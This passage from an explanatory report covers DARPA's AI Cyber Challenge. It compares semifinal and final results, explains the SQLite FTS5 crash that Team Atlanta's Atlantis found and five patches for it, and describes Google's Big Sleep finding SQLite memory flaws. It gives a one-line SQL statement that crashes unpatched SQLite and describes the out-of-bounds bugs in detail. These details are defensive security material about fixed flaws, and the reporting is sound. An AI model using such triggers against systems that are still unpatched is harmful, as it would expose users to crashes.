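Some early reports say that the systems found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities in the final and patched 61%. Those figures use DARPA's first count of 70 planted vulnerabilities, which a note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects to 63. The same article describes the final's 68% patch rate as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but it is a share of all those planted. The share of identified vulnerabilities that were patched rose from 68% in the semifinal (15 of 22) to 80% in the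 final (43 of 54), so most of the improvement was in finding flaws.

The table doesn't measure progress in the technology alone, because the two rounds differed in many ways. The organisers dropped the Linux kernel, the hardest target of 2024. Of the five semifinal projects, only Tika returned, with a single planted flaw, according to Zhang and colleagues' list. Every project now came in the OSS-Fuzz format, and three unscored practice rounds let teams fix the kind of build failure that had hurt 42-b3yond-6ug. But the smaller field made any given flaw less likely to be found, since seven systems have fewer chances than 39. The teams' points aren't comparable at all, because the final added up points for each submission under a new formula.

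The systems also had far more resources in the final. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, while the semifinal had allowed $100 of model use per challenge. Challenges lasted six or 12 hours instead of four, and Kim and colleagues planned for about 1,500 to 3,000 cores on each, up from 192. Carney puts the teams' combined spending on language models at $82,000, less than a quarter of the $350,000 available but still almost $12,000 per team on average.

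The models had also improved by the final, where the three Atlantis used most were OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3. DARPA had lifted its ban on custom models, and Team Atlanta returned to the fine-tuning it had abandoned in 2024, using its own model to help the patching agents choose which parts of the code to read.

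## The SQLite bug and its repair

The only real-world flaw found in the semifinal was a missing check in SQLite's text search. If a user named a search option but left out its value, SQLite crashed.

### Text search in SQLite

SQLite is a database engine packaged as a C library. An application that includes it can use the query language SQL to work with data stored in a file, without a separate database server. SQLite's FTS5 extension adds full-text search, which finds the rows containing a given word. To use it, a user creates a virtual table, which looks like an ordinary table in SQL but is run by FTS5's code.

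FTS5 needs a tokenizer, a component that splits text into searchable pieces called tokens. The default tokenizer makes each run of letters and digits a token, so a search for "base" doesn't find "database". The trigram tokenizer instead makes every three consecutive characters a token, so it splits "database" into "dat", "ata", "tab", "aba", "bas" and "ase". A search for "base" then finds "database" because "bas" and "ase" appear in that order.

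According to SQLite's documentation, the trigram tokenizer has two options. `case_sensitive` controls whether a search distinguishes capital from lowercase letters, and `remove_diacritics` controls whether it ignores accents. Each option needs a value, so someone who wants a case-sensitive search writes `trigram case_sensitive 1`.

### How the crash happens

One statement is enough to cause the crash. Team Atlanta gives this example:

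`CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');`

The value after `case_sensitive` is missing. SQLite splits the quoted text at the spaces, takes the first word as the tokenizer's name and passes the rest to a function as a list of arguments. In simplified form, where n is the number of arguments, the function does this:

```
for i = 0, 2, 4, ... while i < n:
    value = args[i+1]
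    if args[i] is "case_sensitive":
        give an error unless value is 0 or 1
    else if args[i] is "remove_diacritics":
        give an error unless value is 0, 1 or 2
    else:
        give an error
```

The list starts at position 0. A correct statement supplies an option in `args[0]` and its value in `args[1]`. With the value missing, n is 1 and the following happens:

1. The loop starts, because i is 0 and 0 is less than 1.
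2. The function reads `args[1]`, one place past the end of the list. Programmers call this an off-by-one error.
3. SQLite had reserved more memory than the list needed and filled it with zeros. The function therefore gets a zero, which in C is a null pointer, an address that points to nothing.
4. The option's name matches `case_sensitive`, so the function tries to read the first character of the value at that address, and the program crashes.

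The mistake is in step 2, but a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer would normally detect only step 4, because the stray read stays inside a block of memory that SQLite had reserved. A misspelled option with no value causes the same stray read but no crash, since the function never uses the value.

### Five patches

Hanqing Zhao, the Georgia Tech doctoral student who wrote the team's post, compared Atlantis's patch with two from chat models and two from SQLite's maintainers. He wanted a patch to deal with the root cause, which is that arguments must come in pairs. A patch that only avoids the null pointer leaves the stray read in place.

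Zhao gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the crash logs, the triggering statements and the code of the faulty function, with a simple prompt. This was an easier task than Atlantis's, since a full system also has to locate the faulty code and test its repair. All five patches, as printed in the post, prevent the crash for both options, but they check different things:

| Patch | What it checks | Does it still read past the end? |
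|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Whether the value is a null pointer, separately for each option | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Whether there is a value, before handling either option | Yes, but it ignores what it read |
| Atlantis | Whether there is a value, before reading it | No |
| Maintainer's first fix | Whether an argument is left over after the pairs | No |
| Maintainers' later fix | Whether the number of arguments is even, before the loop | No |

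Claude's patch works only because the memory after the list contains zeros. If it contained anything else, the function would treat that as the address of a value, and the null check would not catch it. Zhao makes much the same criticism.

Zhao's claim that GPT-4o's patch protects `case_sensitive` but misses `remove_diacritics` is harder to accept. In the printed patch, the new check comes before both options, so a missing value gives an error whichever one the user named. The check is directly above the line for `case_sensitive`, which may be why Zhao thought it applied only to that option. He may also have judged a slightly different version, since the patch's header indicates four extra lines and the printed text adds only two. The printed version's real weakness is that it leaves the read of `args[i+1]` above the check, so the function still reads past the end and then discards the result.

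Atlantis changed that line to read the value only if the position exists, and to give an error otherwise. Since i goes up in twos, the function can run out of values only when the number of arguments is odd. The patch therefore has the same effect as checking for an even number, and by Zhao's standard it fixed the root cause.

The difference between Atlantis's patch and GPT-4o's is therefore small, and is based on one attempt by each chat model. Atlantis's main achievement was doing the whole job by itself. According to the team, Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build the software, write and revise the patch, and check that it worked.

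Atlantis may not have submitted this patch during the semifinal. DARPA credits the competing systems with finding the SQLite bug but doesn't mention a patch for it. Under the rules, a system could submit a patch only after its discovery of the bug had scored, and this discovery earned no points. The team may have produced the patch, or at least measured the 15 minutes, in a later run.

SQLite used its own repair. Its creator, D. Richard Hipp, wrote the first fix under the username drh. He changed the loop to run only when a full pair of arguments remains and added an error for any leftover argument. He made the same change to two other tokenizers with similar loops. Zhao saw this as a strength of human developers, who remember where similar code might be, but he also noticed that these two changes were unnecessary because both tokenizers already rejected an odd number of arguments. The maintainers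 later removed the extra checks and added a simple check for an even number of arguments at the start of the trigram function.

### The report and the release

The contest organisers had suggested the even-number check when they reported the bug. They posted the report, *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024), from their forum account on 6 August 2024 at 21:33. For each option, they included a statement that triggered the bug, and they said the bug was still in SQLite's code as of 31 July. Hipp's fix is dated 22:49 UTC the same day, about 75 minutes later if the forum also uses UTC.

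On 7 August a forum user reported that both statements also crashed SQLite's command-line program for Windows. The next day another user confirmed that the corrected code gave an ordinary error message. SQLite (2024) included the fix in version 3.46.1 on 13 August. The release notes describe it as "improved robustness" and don't mention a vulnerability or AI.

The report and the fix both came before DEF CON opened on 8 August, so at least the SQLite part of the semifinal must have run before the conference. This contradicts lkmidas's recollection that the organisers handed out the projects during a day at DEF CON. He may have been thinking of the day they presented the results.

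Neither the forum report nor DARPA's announcement names the team that found the bug. The best confirmation from outside the team comes from Wheeler (2024), who had worked with DARPA on the contest and credits Team Atlanta in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*.

### How serious the bug was

The bug lets someone crash a program, but only if they can choose the SQL it runs. In most applications, an attacker would first need another flaw, called an SQL injection, to do that. Some copies of SQLite don't include FTS5, which is optional when the library is built. There is no sign that an attacker could use the bug to read or change data.

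SQLite's developers don't regard most crashes of this kind as vulnerabilities. They point out that someone who can run any SQL can already use up the processor, memory and disk with legal statements, so a crash gives an attacker nothing new. The main exceptions they know of are the Chrome and Safari browsers, which let web pages run SQL inside a restricted environment. The argument is weaker for a service that runs its customers' SQL under time and memory limits, because those limits would stop a runaway query but not a crash.

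The developers also list malicious database files as a possible attack route. SQLite stores each table's definition in the file, so a crafted file might trigger this bug too, but neither the organisers nor the team mentions such an attack.

The bug doesn't appear to have a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. SQLite's CVE list, last updated on 1 August 2026, has no entry for a flaw fixed in version 3.46.1. The list may be incomplete, because outsiders request the numbers and the developers rely on others to point out missing ones. It includes CVE-2020-13632, a null pointer crash in FTS3, an older text-search extension, so a bug as minor as this one could have received a number, but perhaps nobody requested one.

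Zhao accepted that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. It matters mainly because Atlantis found it in a widely used and heavily tested program, and Team Atlanta had not known that SQLite would be in the contest.

### Why it earned no points

DARPA's guide offered points for real-world flaws and made them the second tie-breaker for places in the final, yet the SQLite bug earned nothing. The most likely explanation is the rule that excluded flaws in the large initial commit. The bug was in the public version of SQLite, so it was probably in that commit too.

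This is an inference, since neither DARPA nor the team gives the reason. The team says in a footnote that previously unknown bugs did not count at all, which doesn't match the April rules.

### Conflicting accounts from Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech also says in its August 2024 release that the bug earned no extra points, but otherwise gives a very different account. It says the team noticed discrepancies on the scoreboard, then found and reported a bug "in the competition itself". In a November 2024 release, Georgia Tech says SQLite ran the contest's scoring algorithm.

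DARPA and the team both say that SQLite was one of the challenge projects, and the forum report leaves little doubt of this. The bug it describes is in text search and is unrelated to scoring. The report also shows that the organisers reported the bug to SQLite, although the team may have reported something to the organisers.

The November release suggests how the confusion arose. Zhao led a group that tracked Atlantis's progress during the competition, and Georgia Tech says this tracking led to the discovery. Most likely the group saw an unexpected result on the scoreboard and worked out that Atlantis had found a bug nobody had planted. That would also fit Zhao's statement that the find was "entirely autonomous, without any human intervention", since the group would only have recognised what Atlantis had already found.

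### Whether a fuzzer or a language model found it

None of these accounts identifies which part of Atlantis triggered the bug. Zhao presents the find as a success for generative AI, and the November release even calls Atlantis a large language model. But Zhao's post describes the models' work in detail only for the patch. Kim later said the team found its semifinal bugs with traditional tools, which suggests that a fuzzer triggered this one.

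In the organisers' report, each triggering statement has a space between the option's name and the closing quotation mark. This is weak evidence that a fuzzer produced the statements, because fuzzers often delete characters, and deleting the 1 from a valid statement such as `trigram case_sensitive 1` would leave that space. But a person or a language model could also have left it, and the organisers may have rewritten the statements.

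However, the bug had survived years of fuzzing by others, which might suggest that Atlantis did something new. It may have used a language model to write better starting inputs, or its harness may just have reached code that other fuzzers rarely tested. A fuzzer probably found the bug, and the main evidence for this is Kim's statement.

### Google's Big Sleep

The bug most clearly influenced Google Project Zero, the company's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, which was developing an AI agent called Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. Project Zero (2024) says that Atlantis's discovery inspired it to test the agent on SQLite, to see if it could find a more serious bug. Big Sleep already existed under the name Naptime, so Team Atlanta influenced the choice of target more than the method.

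The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent found a flaw in `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 upward but uses −1 for the row identifier. The faulty function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a list. A query that filtered on the row identifier therefore made SQLite write to position −2, before the start of the list.

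This bug was more serious than the one Atlantis found because it overwrote memory, so an attacker could probably have used it to do more than crash the program. Google reported it in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google announced the find on 1 November. Project Zero believed it was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The Atlantis bug doesn't contradict that claim because it was a null pointer crash.

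Project Zero published parts of its agent's work, which are good evidence of how a model found the flaw. The agent first tried a test that needed a missing component, switched to `generate_series`, and eventually produced a one-line query that caused a crash. The researchers then looked for the same flaw with AFL, a widely used fuzzer, but didn't find it in 150 hours of processor time. They noted that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, where most random changes produce invalid statements, and thought a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

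In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Walker (2025) writes in *A summer of security* that the agent used information from Google's threat intelligence group to find the flaw, which was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Joyce (2025) adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the agent's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Walker and Joyce are both Google executives. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to explain how it had foiled the attack.

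SQLite's list confirms the flaw and its fix on 27 June 2025, but does not confirm the planned attack. Google calls the flaw critical, while SQLite's developers say that someone who can already inject SQL could use it to make SQLite read past the end of an array.

Google also reported CVE-2025-7709 that month, a flaw in FTS5 that could make SQLite write outside the memory it had reserved. The advisory, quoted in *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), rates the flaw moderate and doesn't credit Big Sleep, so a person may have found it without AI.

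### SQLite and machine-found bugs

SQLite's developers have since received AI bug reports of very uneven quality. Their CVE list includes six numbers from 2026 for supposed bugs that nobody could reproduce and that the developers think were AI hallucinations. It also includes a real flaw in FTS5 that allowed a write past the end of reserved memory. That flaw received two CVE numbers and was fixed in June 2026.

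On 17 May 2026 SQLite opened a separate forum for bug reports. *About This Forum* requires anyone who finds a bug with an AI agent, a fuzzer, a static analyser or a similar tool to report it there, and bans AI-generated bug reports from the main forum. The AIxCC organisers' report of August 2024 would now belong in the new forum, whichever part of Atlantis found the bug.
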